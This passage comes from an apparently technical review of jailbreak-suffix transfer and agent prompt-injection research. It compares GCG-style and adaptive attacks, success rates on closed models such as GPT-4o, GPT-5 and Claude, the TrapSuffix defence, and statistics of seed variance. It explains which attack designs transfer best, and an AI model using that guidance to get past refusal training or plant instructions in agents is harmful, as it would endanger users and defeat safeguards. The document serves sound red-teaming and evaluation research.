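Jeong and colleagues describe their results as strong transfer, at levels comparable to or above those of 2023. This is true on GPT-3.5, but on GPT-4o the highest of their eight success rates is 1.8%, compared with about 30% for the 2023 suffixes on GPT-4. Their overall average for SlotGCG with standard GCG is roughly 25%, but that includes Vicuna, the source model. The same attack averages 2.5% on the three newer closed models.

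Even these low rates may be somewhat too high, because people did not check GPT-4's classifications of which responses were harmful. When people checked its classifications for open models, the success rate of ordinary GCG on Qwen 2.5 dropped from 98% to 68%.

Neither paper shows that GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o resists transferred attacks in general. RAILS did better on GPT-4 Turbo, and SALSA did better on GPT-4o with a hundred suffixes per request.

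### Planting text for an agent to read

The experiment with the newest closed models comes from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026), by David Hofer, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich. The paper is about prompt injection against AI agents, which use tools such as email or online banking on someone's behalf. The attacker plants an instruction in a document or message that the agent will read, hoping the agent will obey it.

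The planted instruction is often something the agent would be right to do if its user asked, such as sending an email or deleting a file. To resist the attack, the agent has to notice that the instruction didn't come from its user, whereas a chatbot refusing a harmful request has to recognize that what the user wants is harmful. Training can improve one of these abilities without improving the other, so a low attack success rate in this experiment is weak evidence about how reliably models refuse harmful requests.

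The ETH researchers used AgentDojo, a simulated environment with an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and a Slack-style chat system. In each of the four, they combined each of five ordinary tasks with each of four malicious ones, for 80 task pairs in total. Software then checked whether the agent had carried out the malicious action, for instance whether money had left the account. No judge had to interpret text, which is an advantage over all the studies above.

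They adapted GCG to place 15 optimised tokens before the planted instruction and 15 after it. They ran the search with four seeds for every task pair and tried each resulting attack six times. With direct access to Qwen3-4B, attacks optimised for a single task succeeded 23.0% of the time and universal attacks 24.1%.

One study measured transfer by choosing 20 task pairs with attacks that had succeeded at least once on Qwen3-4B and sending those attacks unchanged to seven other models.

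| Target | Optimised for one task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% each | below 2% each |

Choosing attacks that had already worked raises the success rates, from 23.0% to 61.3% on the source model. The figures therefore overstate what an attacker could expect from an untested attack. The failures, however, are more informative than those of ordinary GCG in the IRIS experiments, because every attack here had worked on its source model. Without such selection, transferred GCG attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on GPT-5.

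Hofer and colleagues conclude that the attacks are largely specific to a model family. The attacks kept working on Qwen models with up to 59 times as many parameters as the source, so size alone is not the barrier. But all four targets from outside the family are commercial products, and the experiment had no open-weight target from another developer. The results therefore can't separate the effect of a different model family from the effects of a company's safety training and any other defences it runs. The experiment also used only one source model, and the researchers acknowledge that optimising on several could raise the success rates.

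GCG was compared with a black-box search called TAP. In TAP, one language model writes the text to be planted, a second scores how the agent reacts, and the first revises the text using that score. This is an adaptive attack because it relies on the target's replies. With GPT-5 as the writer, the universal version of TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 4.7% of the time on GPT-5 itself. The single-task version did about as well, averaging 44.6% on Qwen3-4B and 4.5% on GPT-5.

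Universal TAP had an average success rate of 4.7%, but over four attempts it succeeded at least once on 30.0% of the task pairs, compared with about 14% for the single-task version. The 30.0% must come from more than four responses per pair, because four responses at an average of 4.7% could give at most 18.8%. Presumably each attempt includes all six trials of the attack, for a total of 24 responses per pair.

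Using only the transferred attacks would have given an estimated success rate below 1% against GPT-5 on these tasks, but the adaptive search achieved a rate at least four times as high. Access to the target explains only some of that gap, since TAP also did almost twice as well as GCG on Qwen3-4B, where both methods had direct access to the model. Universal TAP succeeded on GPT-5 only 0.4% of the time when the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks, so a better writer than GPT-5 might well raise TAP's rate further.

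GPT-5 often avoided the attacks by requesting more details before acting. Planted instructions that depend on the agent continuing on its own then fail, whether or not the model has detected an attack. The long strings used in 2023 confused GPT-4, which had a similar effect on its score.

Other work on prompt injection has had mixed results. Hofer and colleagues cite a public competition (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) in which 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen failed on every closed model. They also cite Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), who used reinforcement learning to produce transferable suffixes with high success rates on several frontier models. The failure of GCG suffixes from one small model therefore doesn't show that transfer fails in general.

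### Why the rates do not form a trend

The table below lists the main results in order of publication, though the tests took place earlier. Each row is for one attack string per request, except that PaLM-2 had eight chances to respond.

| Study and attack | Published | Source models | Requests | Judge | Closed targets and rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, GCG | 2023 | Vicuna 7B and 13B, Guanaco 7B and 13B | 388 | Reasonable attempt, partly decided by people | GPT-3.5 (March 2023) 47.4%, GPT-4 (March 2023) 29.1%, Claude Instant 1 37.6%, Claude 2 1.8%, PaLM-2 36.1% |
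| Huang and colleagues, IRIS with GCG | April 2025 | Llama 3 8B | 50 | Llama Guard 2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo 86%, GPT-4 30%, GPT-4o 22%, GPT-4o-mini 22% |
| Huang and colleagues, IRIS with AutoDAN | April 2025 | Llama 3 8B | 50 | Llama Guard 2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo 90%, GPT-4 52%, GPT-4o 76%, GPT-4o-mini 86%, o1-mini 54%, o1-preview 48%, o3-mini 66% |
| Xu and colleagues, TAO-Attack | 2026 | Vicuna 7B | Probably 50 | Phrase list, GPT-4 Turbo, then people | GPT-3.5 Turbo 82%, GPT-4 Turbo 8%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 6%, Gemini 2 Flash 4% |
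| Jeong and colleagues, GCG suffix | 2026 | Vicuna 7B | 388 | Phrase list, then GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo 3.1%, GPT-4o 0.0%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 1.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.0% |
| Hofer and colleagues, universal GCG, prompt injection | June 2026 | Qwen3-4B | 20 task pairs | Software check of the agent's actions | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 below 2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 7.7% |

The rates rise and then fall sharply down the table, but the attack and almost everything else also change from row to row. Only the combination of ordinary GCG and GPT-3.5 appears in four of the studies, with success rates of 34.3% in 2023, 20% in 2025, and 30% and 3.1% in 2026. The two 2026 rates are especially hard to reconcile because they differ by about a factor of ten, even though both are for a universal suffix optimised on Vicuna 7B for 500 steps. Xu and colleagues' test included requests they had used to optimise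 the suffix, which would raise their rate, but they also had people check the results, which would tend to lower it. The two groups also optimised on different requests and will have used different random seeds.

Results reported for GPT-3.5 Turbo may come from different models, because OpenAI has served several versions under that name. If a paper gives only the name, readers can't tell which version was attacked. OpenAI may also have patched the model against adversarial suffixes between experiments.

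A paper's date also doesn't reliably show how old its target models are. Both 2026 papers that used Vicuna reported their highest success rates on closed models against GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model. Sorting results by the target model's release date doesn't help much, because GPT-4o would have rates of 0%, 22% and 76% at the same date.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable because the attack, the requests and the judge stay the same. In those that use Vicuna, attacks mostly succeed less often on newer models. A single 2023 suffix succeeded on 37.6% of requests to Claude Instant 1 and 1.8% of requests to Claude 2, though Claude Instant 1 was a lighter product, not just an older version of Claude 2. In both 2026 papers, success rates are much lower for every later model tested than for GPT-3.5.

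Suffixes from Llama 3 worked more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4, the opposite of the pattern with Vicuna. The AutoDAN version of IRIS succeeded on 26% of the 200 HarmBench requests for GPT-4 and 56% for GPT-4o. The 95% confidence intervals are about 20% to 32% and 49% to 63%, so sampling error does not explain the difference. A researcher who used only Vicuna would think OpenAI's models had become much harder to attack, so the apparent trend depends on which open model the suffixes come from.

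None of these studies tested a model released since mid-2026. The ETH experiment included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, but tested them only with prompt injection. The newest closed model in the table that was tested with transferred suffixes attached to harmful requests is Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from 2025.

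## Why does a suffix work on one model and fail on another?

A transferred suffix can fail because the target resists suffixes in general, or because the search fitted the suffix to details of the source model that the target doesn't share. Both produce the same low success rate. A good theory of transfer would help a researcher decide which explanation is more likely for a given target.

### Ideas from image recognition

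Ball and colleagues trace the question back to work on image classifiers. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues found that different classifiers tend to learn similar non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the correct label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. An attack on such a pattern can work on any model that relies on it. The same year, Demontis and colleagues linked transfer to the complexity of the models and the similarity of their gradients. If two models' gradients point in similar directions, a change that increases one model's error will probably increase the other's.

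On either account, similar models should share weaknesses. But similarity is harder to define for chatbots, because refusal comes mostly from a late stage of training. Two chatbots can have the same pre-training but different refusal training, or similar refusal training but different pre-training. A theory of suffix transfer therefore has to specify what kind of similarity matters.

### Did Vicuna work because it imitated ChatGPT?

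Zou and colleagues suggested that Vicuna's suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. The suffixes did much worse on Claude Instant 1, which fits this explanation. The 31.7% for PaLM-2 is inconclusive. It seems to count against the explanation, since Vicuna wasn't trained on PaLM-2's answers, but it allows for eight responses per request. If every response to every request had the same chance of being harmful, the rate for a single response would be 4.7%.

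In the TAO-Attack experiments, a suffix from Vicuna again worked far better on GPT-3.5 than on two Gemini models. That fits the conjecture, but GPT-3.5 may simply be easier to attack. Suffixes from Llama 3, which isn't known to be an imitation of ChatGPT, also worked on GPT-3.5 in the IRIS experiments.

A better test keeps the attack and the target fixed and changes only the source. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran one in *TrapSuffix* while testing a defence. They optimised suffixes on each of three open models that lacked the defence, using an attack newer than GCG and designed for transfer, then sent the suffixes to closed models. Each success rate appears to be based on 100 requests.

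| Source model | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14% | 11% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 3% | 1% |

Vicuna was the worst source for GPT-3.5, although it should have been the best if imitation were the main cause of transfer. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.6% to 7% for Vicuna and 9% to 22% for Llama 3, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The GPT-3.5 Turbo in this test may be a later version than the ChatGPT that Vicuna imitated, and GCG might have given a different ranking. The conjecture could still be right about 2023, but imitating a model's answers does not by itself make another model a good source for attacks on it.

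### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues avoided most of the uncertainty about closed models by studying transfer among 13 open ones. They repeated Zou and colleagues' searches on Vicuna 7B alone, on Vicuna 7B and 13B together, and on those two with Guanaco 7B and 13B. For each set of models, they ran three searches of up to 24 hours and kept the suffix with the lowest loss from each search. They took their 25 training requests from a varied selection of 50 in AdvBench because the full benchmark is repetitive, with 25 requests containing the word "bomb". They tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests, which should favour the attacker, and used Llama Guard to judge the responses.

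Transfer was inconsistent. Suffixes from two of the three source sets had some success on MPT-7B-Chat, and those from the two Vicuna-only sets had some on Guanaco 7B. Transfer sometimes failed on OpenChat 3.5, and the mean ΔASR was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling-7B-β. These last three models gave no harmful answers to the AdvBench requests without a suffix, so there were no negative values to set to zero, and the zero means show that the suffixes didn't obtain a single harmful answer. Among closed models, Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

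The Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling models had all gone through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from judgements about which answers are better. Its forms include the reinforcement learning described at the start of this reference and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The remaining seven models had no safety training of this kind. Meade and colleagues suspected that this was the important difference, so they looked more closely at models whose developers had used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers.

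They made three such models themselves from the base version of Llama 2 7B. They trained Saferpaca on a general instruction dataset with 2,000 safety examples, SelfAlign on examples that a base model had written under human guidelines, and DistilLlama2 on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. Without an attack, these models seemed nearly as safe as the preference-optimised ones. Across five benchmarks, Llama Guard flagged harmful answers to an average of 2.1% of requests for Saferpaca, 4.8% for SelfAlign and 0.2% for DistilLlama2, compared with 0.0% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 1.0% for Starling-7B-β.

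When Meade and colleagues ran GCG directly on the fine-tuned models, ΔASR was high within the first few steps. It rose more slowly on Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling-7B-β and ended lower. Similarly, suffixes from 21 source sets often worked on Saferpaca and on Koala, another fine-tuned model, but almost never on Llama 2 7B Chat or Starling-7B-β. A model can evidently learn to refuse plain requests without learning to refuse the same requests with a suffix added.

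DistilLlama2 also tests the imitation conjecture. It was trained on Llama 2 7B Chat's answers and shares its base model, so it is closer to its teacher than Vicuna was to ChatGPT. Yet suffixes from each of the 21 source sets, including DistilLlama2, had almost no effect on Llama 2 7B Chat.

The comparison doesn't isolate preference optimisation as the cause. Meta put far more work into the safety of Llama 2 than fine-tuning on 2,000 safety examples requires, so the amount of safety training differed along with the method. A fair test would use the same data and effort for both methods.

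Meade and colleagues also used six preference-optimised models as sources, both individually and in three pairs. None produced suffixes that transferred consistently, but this is weak evidence about the target models because many of the suffixes barely worked on their own source. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 13B had an average ΔASR of 4 points on that same model. When the search covered both sizes of Llama 2, two of the three suffixes obtained no harmful answers from either.

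Suffixes from Llama 2 7B also failed on Llama 2 13B, and those from 13B failed on 7B. But Hofer and colleagues found that attacks from a small Qwen model kept working on much larger Qwen models. Attacks therefore do not reliably transfer between models in the same family.

### Does the contrast hold for newer models?

Some newer evidence supports the contrast Meade and colleagues drew. Du and colleagues attacked three open models directly. Of these, only Vicuna lacks preference optimisation. The table gives the attacks' success rates on 100 requests, with no defence and with GPT-4o as the judge.

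| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 71% | 28% | 7% |
| Probe sampling (a faster GCG) | 64% | 21% | 6% |
| AutoDAN | 49% | 61% | 29% |
| The attack designed for transfer | 81% | 89% | 38% |
| JSAA (random changes to the suffix) | 77% | 94% | 85% |

The contrast is very strong with GCG but reverses with JSAA, where both preference-optimised models did worse than Vicuna. In *SoK*, a review and benchmark of jailbreak attacks, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for an adaptive attack that combines a prompt template with a search over tokens, which succeeded on 97% of requests to Llama 3 8B. (These are not the Xu and colleagues who developed TAO-Attack.) The apparent robustness to suffixes in general may have been at least partly robustness to GCG in particular.

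Even with GCG, a model's training method doesn't reliably predict whether a suffix will work. Ball and colleagues tested how often a suffix optimised for one request works on other requests to the same model. The success rate was highest on Qwen 2.5 3B and lowest on Llama 3.2 1B, although both models had supervised fine-tuning, DPO and further reinforcement learning. Vicuna 13B, which had only supervised fine-tuning, fell between them, as did Llama 2 7B Chat. So newer models don't divide simply into robust preference-optimised models and fragile fine-tuned ones.

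### What changes inside the target

A model's training method is the same whichever suffix is used, so it can't explain why some suffixes work on that model and others fail. Ball and colleagues looked for the difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt. The results below come from a later revision of their paper, which first appeared in October 2025.

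The researchers ran GCG with 100 seeds for each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, producing 10,000 suffixes for each of the four models. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't optimised for, or 990,000 combinations per model. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 judged the answers, and a person who checked 2,000 of its decisions agreed with 98.65% of them.

The analysis rests on an earlier finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024), who located a direction in a model's activations that is closely tied to refusal. When they subtracted it, the model refused harmful requests less often, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Ball and colleagues computed this refusal direction r from two sets of requests:

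r = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

They took the activations from the final token and from the layer where the direction had the greatest effect on behaviour. Write a(p) for the activation at the end of a request p, and a(p,s) for the activation once suffix s follows it. The dot product ⟨a, r⟩, which multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds up the results, measures how far an activation extends along the refusal direction. Ball and colleagues then defined three quantities:

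refusal connectivity = ⟨a(p), r⟩

suffix push = ⟨a(p), r⟩ − ⟨a(p,s), r⟩

orthogonal shift = ‖a⊥(p,s) − a⊥(p)‖

Here a⊥ is what remains of an activation after removing the part that lies along r:

a⊥ = a − (⟨a, r⟩ / ⟨r, r⟩) r

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let r be (1, 0), let the activation for a request be (5, 1), and let a suffix change it to (2, 3). The refusal connectivity is 5. The suffix push is 5 − 2 = 3, the drop in the refusal component. The orthogonal shift is 3 − 1 = 2, the size of the change in the other number.

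Ball and colleagues used these quantities to predict which combinations of request and suffix would succeed. They fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression, which models the odds of success. It gives each request and each suffix its own baseline, because some requests are easy with any suffix and some suffixes work on many requests. Each coefficient is the change in the log odds of success when a quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. Asterisks mark coefficients that are not statistically significant.

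| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 to Qwen | Qwen to Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18* | −1.26 | −1.64* |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 | −0.99* |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.59* |
| Share of variation explained | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

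Only the last two columns of numbers describe transfer between models. The first four describe transfer between requests on one model, so most of the evidence is only indirectly relevant to the main question.

Suffix push is the most consistent predictor. An increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen and 37 on Llama 2, but by only 2.9 on Llama 3.2. With every quantity at its average, the regression estimates that a typical suffix has a 2.9% chance of success on a typical request to Qwen. Increasing push by one standard deviation raises this to 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase raises the chance from 0.14% to 0.41%.

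Refusal connectivity is harder to interpret. When Ball and colleagues used it as the only predictor, it was significant only on Vicuna (−1.54). When the regression also included push, it became a clear negative predictor on Qwen and Llama 2. The definitions suggest why, since connectivity minus push equals ⟨a(p,s), r⟩, the refusal component that remains after the suffix is added. If two requests receive the same push, the one with higher initial connectivity keeps a larger refusal component, and the model is more likely to refuse it.

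Orthogonal shift predicts success on all four models when it is the only predictor, with coefficients from 0.08 to 2.54. When the regression also includes push, the sign of orthogonal shift's effect varies by model, and also by suffix because the regression has interaction terms. On Qwen, the coefficient of 0.29 applies to a suffix with average push. For a suffix with one standard deviation more push, the effect of orthogonal shift is 0.29 − 0.91 = −0.62. Ball and colleagues treat the interaction terms as small, which is reasonable compared with the effect of push but not compared with that of orthogonal shift.

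They also checked whether a suffix transfers better between requests with similar meanings. It does, but similarity alone explained at most 5% of the variation. On Vicuna, the effect was statistically significant but explained practically none of the variation, which can happen with 990,000 observations.

These results plausibly explain how a suffix works on a given model, but they don't fully explain transfer. Push depends on both the suffix and the target, and the results don't show why a search on one model should find text that produces a large push on another. Measuring push also requires the target's activations, so outsiders can't use it to interpret a failed attack on a closed model.

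### Why transfer can run mostly one way

Ball and colleagues studied transfer between one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse, which they describe as better transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the predictors of success resembled those for Qwen's own suffixes. In the other direction, no predictor was significant, probably because there were too few successes to analyse.

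This asymmetry may arise because Qwen is an easy target for suffixes from any source, or because a search on a resistant model might succeed only when it finds an unusually strong suffix, which then works on other models too. Two models are not enough to separate these explanations, because suffixes transferred from the more resistant model always target the less resistant one. There is some sign that Llama 3.2's suffixes were not especially strong. With all predictors at their averages, a typical one had a 0.15% chance of success on Qwen, compared with 2.9% for Qwen's own suffixes.

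Du and colleagues tested suffixes from three source models on the same seven targets, which lets us compare the sources. Xu and colleagues define the transfer ratio as the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source. An attack that works on 80% of requests to the source and 20% of requests to the target has a ratio of 0.25. The ratios below are calculated from the rates that Du and colleagues report, assuming that the same suffixes produced both the direct and the transferred rates.

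| Source | Success on source | Average on four open targets | Average on three closed targets | Ratio, open | Ratio, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 20.8% | 15.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Vicuna 13B | 81% | 16.0% | 2.0% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89% | 10.0% | 10.3% | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Llama 3 was the hardest of the three source models to attack directly, and its suffixes transferred best. They had the highest or joint highest success rate on five of the seven targets and came within two percentage points of the highest on the other two. This supports the idea that a resistant source filters out weak suffixes. Resemblance between source and target, at least as judged by family name, would not have predicted this result. On the one Qwen target, suffixes from Llama 3 succeeded 16% of the time and those from Qwen 2.5 only 3%.

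A resistant source model can help only if the search for a suffix succeeds on it. That would explain why Meade and colleagues got so little transfer from Llama 2 and Gemma, and why ordinary GCG suffixes from Llama 3 did so badly on GPT-4o in the IRIS experiments. But three sources and one attack are little evidence for a general rule, and Llama 3 differs from Vicuna in many ways besides its resistance.

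Xu and colleagues calculated ratios for 13 attacks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B as sources and three newer open models as targets. They didn't include GCG. The attack most like a suffix attack was the adaptive one described above, which had an average ratio of 0.46. Most of the others rely on readable prompts, and their average ratios range from 0.14 for CipherChat, which writes requests in cipher, to 2.62 for DrAttack, which splits them into parts.

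A transfer ratio above 1 means that an attack works better on the target than on the source model used to create it. Three attacks had average ratios above 1, and Xu and colleagues think the likely reason is that the source was safer than the target. That explanation is reasonable for individual pairs of models, but averaging the ratios exaggerates the effect. Elsewhere in their benchmark, DrAttack succeeded on 2.5% of requests to Claude and 49.5% of requests to DeepSeek. When the source rate is as low as 2.5%, even a modest success rate on the target produces a large ratio, which then dominates the average. If the benchmark's rates also apply to the transfer test, DrAttack averaged 26.1% on the four sources and 11.4% on the targets, for an overall ratio of 0.44. The same calculation lowers PAIR's ratio from 1.34 to 0.73 and Flip's from 1.32 to 0.52. Transfer ratios are therefore hard to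 interpret without the two success rates.

### A small change that stops transfer

Du and colleagues also tested whether suffixes transfer from a model to a slightly altered copy of it. They made the copies with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. The correction added about 16 megabytes to models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They reported a success rate of zero on the adapted copies for suffixes that had worked on the original Qwen, Llama 3 and Vicuna.

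The adaptation was the TrapSuffix defence, which Du and colleagues designed to disrupt suffix searches. They chose 100 rare "trap" strings and trained the model so that a search would tend to drift towards suffixes containing them. Further training made harmful answers less likely after a trap string, so that many searches would end in a useless suffix. If a suffix containing a trap string worked anyway, the defender could recognise it. The harmful requests used for training and testing both came from JailbreakBench, so the adapted models may have been trained on the test requests. These results don't show that ordinary fine-tuning, such as for customer service, would stop transfer.

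The scoring also needs care. Du and colleagues don't count an attack as successful if its suffix contains a recognisable trap string. This hardly affects the zero for suffixes from the original models, which should rarely contain one. It matters a great deal for suffixes optimised on the adapted copies. The attack designed for transfer obtained 91 harmful answers from the adapted models, and the reported success rate is still zero because all 91 suffixes were traceable. The counts appear to cover 100 requests to each of three models, so the true rate of harmful answers was about 30%, compared with 69% before the adaptation. (The paper's abstract also gives an average success rate "below 0.01%" over all the attacks, where its own results show about 1%.)

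The adapted models answered harmfully in about 30% of direct attacks, but almost never when the suffix came from their own originals. They shared an architecture, a tokeniser and all of their pre-training with those originals, and their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by between one and four points. The original therefore looks like an ideal source model, but a researcher using suffixes from it would have concluded that the adapted model was almost invulnerable.

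### A robust target or an unsuitable source?

Llama 2 7B Chat has no specially designed defence, but its results support the same conclusion. In the study by Meade and colleagues, no suffix from Vicuna or Guanaco worked on it. But when they replicated the original GCG experiment by running the search on Llama 2 itself, three suffixes succeeded on an average of 38% of new requests, and the best reached about 60%. The gap is partly due to scoring, because the replication counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, which is more lenient than Llama Guard. Even so, GCG can find suffixes that work on Llama 2 7B Chat when it has that model's weights.

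Robustness is a better explanation for Llama 2 13B, because suffixes found on other models failed and searches run directly on it gained only 4 points on average. However, this only shows robustness to one search method with a 24-hour limit.

A failed transfer shows only that one suffix doesn't work on one target. The target may resist such attacks in general, or the suffix may depend on peculiarities of the model it was developed on. If the target's weights are public, searching for a suffix directly on the target can help to separate these explanations. If the weights are not public, the failure is stronger evidence of resistance when the suffix had worked on its source and on several unrelated models, because such a suffix is less likely to depend on one model's peculiarities.

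Testing suffixes from more source models also helps, though perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose a researcher thinks a closed model is equally likely to be vulnerable or completely robust, and that suffixes from any one source have a 20% chance of working on a vulnerable model. After one source fails, the probability that the model is vulnerable falls from 50% to 44%. After five fail, it falls to 25% if the sources succeed or fail independently on a vulnerable model. The results from five relatives of LLaMA would not be independent, so the probability would stay closer to 44%.

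## How much does the estimate depend on random seeds?

When a suffix fails on a closed model, another optimiser seed might still have produced one that worked. The target's answers and its training are also partly random. The developer trained the model once, and a second run on the same data would have produced a somewhat different model.

Collecting more responses averages out the randomness in the target's answers and takes few resources. Averaging out the randomness in the search requires more suffixes, each of which can take hours of computing to find. An outsider can't average out the randomness in the target's training, because the company offers only the one model it trained.

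### Splitting one response into its causes

Suppose a researcher makes S suffixes with different optimiser seeds, sends each of them with the same P requests, and collects R responses to every combination. A response scores 1 if the judge counts it as harmful and 0 if not, and the ASR is the mean of all the scores. One can write the score y of a single response as a sum:

y = μ + a(s) + b(p) + c(s,p) + e

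Here μ is the average rate defined earlier, the mean of q(s,p) over suffixes and requests. The term a(s) is how much better or worse than average suffix s does across all requests, and b(p) is how much easier or harder than average request p is across all suffixes. The term c(s,p) accounts for suffix s working unusually well or badly on request p, and e is the difference between the score and q(s,p), the probability of a harmful response.

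Suppose a suffix works on 40% of requests and the average is 20%, so a is +20 points. 30% of suffixes work on the request, so b is +10. Adding a and b to the average gives an expected success rate of 50%, but this suffix works on this request 65% of the time, so c is +15. On this attempt the target answers harmfully, which scores 100%, so e is +35. The average and the four terms add up to the score, 20 + 20 + 10 + 15 + 35 = 100.

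Each of the four deviations averages zero and none is correlated with the others. The variance of the mean is therefore the sum of their variances, each divided by the number of draws that the experiment makes of it. There are S draws of a, P draws of b, S × P draws of c, and S × P × R draws of e:

variance of the ASR = σs²/S + σp²/P + σsp²/(SP) + σr²/(SPR)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. The last component, σr², is the average of q(1 − q), because a yes-or-no outcome with probability q has that variance. The formula assumes that the seeds are independent, that the requests are a random sample of those the researcher cares about, and that every suffix is tested with every request. Its first term doesn't contain P or R, so adding requests or responses can't reduce it.

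### Three suffixes and a hundred requests

Suppose that the mean rate is 20% and that the components σs², σp², σsp² and σr² are 0.04, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.05 (all invented values). A σs² of 0.04 means that the success rates of suffixes from different seeds have a standard deviation of 20 points, so many suffixes barely work and a few work well. The four components must add up to 0.16, the variance of a single yes-or-no result with a 20% chance of success (0.2 × 0.8).

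With three suffixes, a hundred requests and one response each, the variance is 0.04/3 + 0.04/100 + 0.03/300 + 0.05/300 = 0.0140, and the standard error is 11.8 points. A researcher who treated the 300 results as independent would calculate 0.16/300 instead and report a standard error of 2.3 points, about a fifth of the correct one. Other designs give these results:

| Suffixes | Requests | Responses to each combination | Total responses | Standard error |
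|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 388 | 1 | 388 | 20.1 points |
| 3 | 100 | 1 | 300 | 11.8 points |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 3,000 | 11.8 points |
| 3 | 400 | 1 | 1,200 | 11.6 points |
| 30 | 10 | 1 | 300 | 7.5 points |
| 30 | 100 | 1 | 3,000 | 4.2 points |

Quadrupling the number of requests lowers the standard error by only 0.2 points, and even an unlimited number would leave it at 11.5 points. Testing thirty suffixes on ten requests each gives a better estimate than testing three suffixes on four hundred requests each, and requires only a quarter as many responses.

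Even 11.8 points understates the uncertainty, because the researcher would have to estimate σs² from the same three suffixes. A standard 95% interval based on three values extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the mean, compared with about two in a large sample. Here the interval would run from 0% to 71%.

Many of the published rates on closed models come from the design in the first row, a single universal suffix sent with many requests. Researchers can't estimate σs² from one suffix, so any error bar on such a rate covers only variation in the requests and responses. Variation between suffixes may help explain why two 2026 rates for ordinary GCG on GPT-3.5 Turbo were 30% and 3.1%, although both suffixes came from 500 steps on Vicuna 7B. If suffixes varied as much as in this example, the difference between two such experiments would have a standard deviation of about 28 points, so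 a gap of 27 points would be unremarkable.

Researchers use few suffixes because the searches are slow. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Breadth Beats Depth* that one GCG search on Llama 2 7B Chat took 471 minutes on a consumer graphics card, so thirty searches would take almost ten days.

### When every suffix fails

The formula is little help when nothing works, because the observed variance is then zero. But failures do put a limit on how common working suffixes can be. Call a suffix working if it succeeds on at least some stated share of requests, say 10%, and let θ be the proportion of seeds that yield one. The chance that S independent seeds all miss is (1 − θ)^S. The 95% upper bound on θ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

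θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/S)

| Seeds tried, none successful | Upper bound on the share of seeds that would succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

After three failures, it remains possible that most seeds would have produced a working suffix. Testing each suffix on 388 requests firmly establishes that those three are useless, but the sample is still only three suffixes. Treating the 1,164 failures as independent would therefore be a mistake, and would put the average success rate below 0.3%. The 0.0% that Jeong and colleagues obtained on GPT-4o with an ordinary GCG suffix has the same limitation. It puts the success rate for that suffix below about 1%, but because it covers only one suffix, the upper bound on the share of seeds that would do better is 95%.

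An attacker may also try more seeds than the researcher. If one seed in five yields a working suffix, a researcher who tries three seeds has a 51% chance of finding none, while an attacker who tries twenty has a 99% chance of finding at least one.

The bound covers every suffix the search produces, including those that don't work on any model. Meade and colleagues found that two of their three suffixes for the Llama 2 pair failed even on the source models. A researcher who wants to know how often suffixes transfer once they work on their source models would have to exclude those two, which leaves one suffix and raises the bound back to 95%.

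### How much do optimiser seeds matter in practice?

The example's conclusion depends on σs², the variance between suffixes, and there is little evidence of its size. Zou and colleagues reported results for only the better of their two Vicuna suffixes on each target, so readers can't tell how much the results differed between the two seeds.

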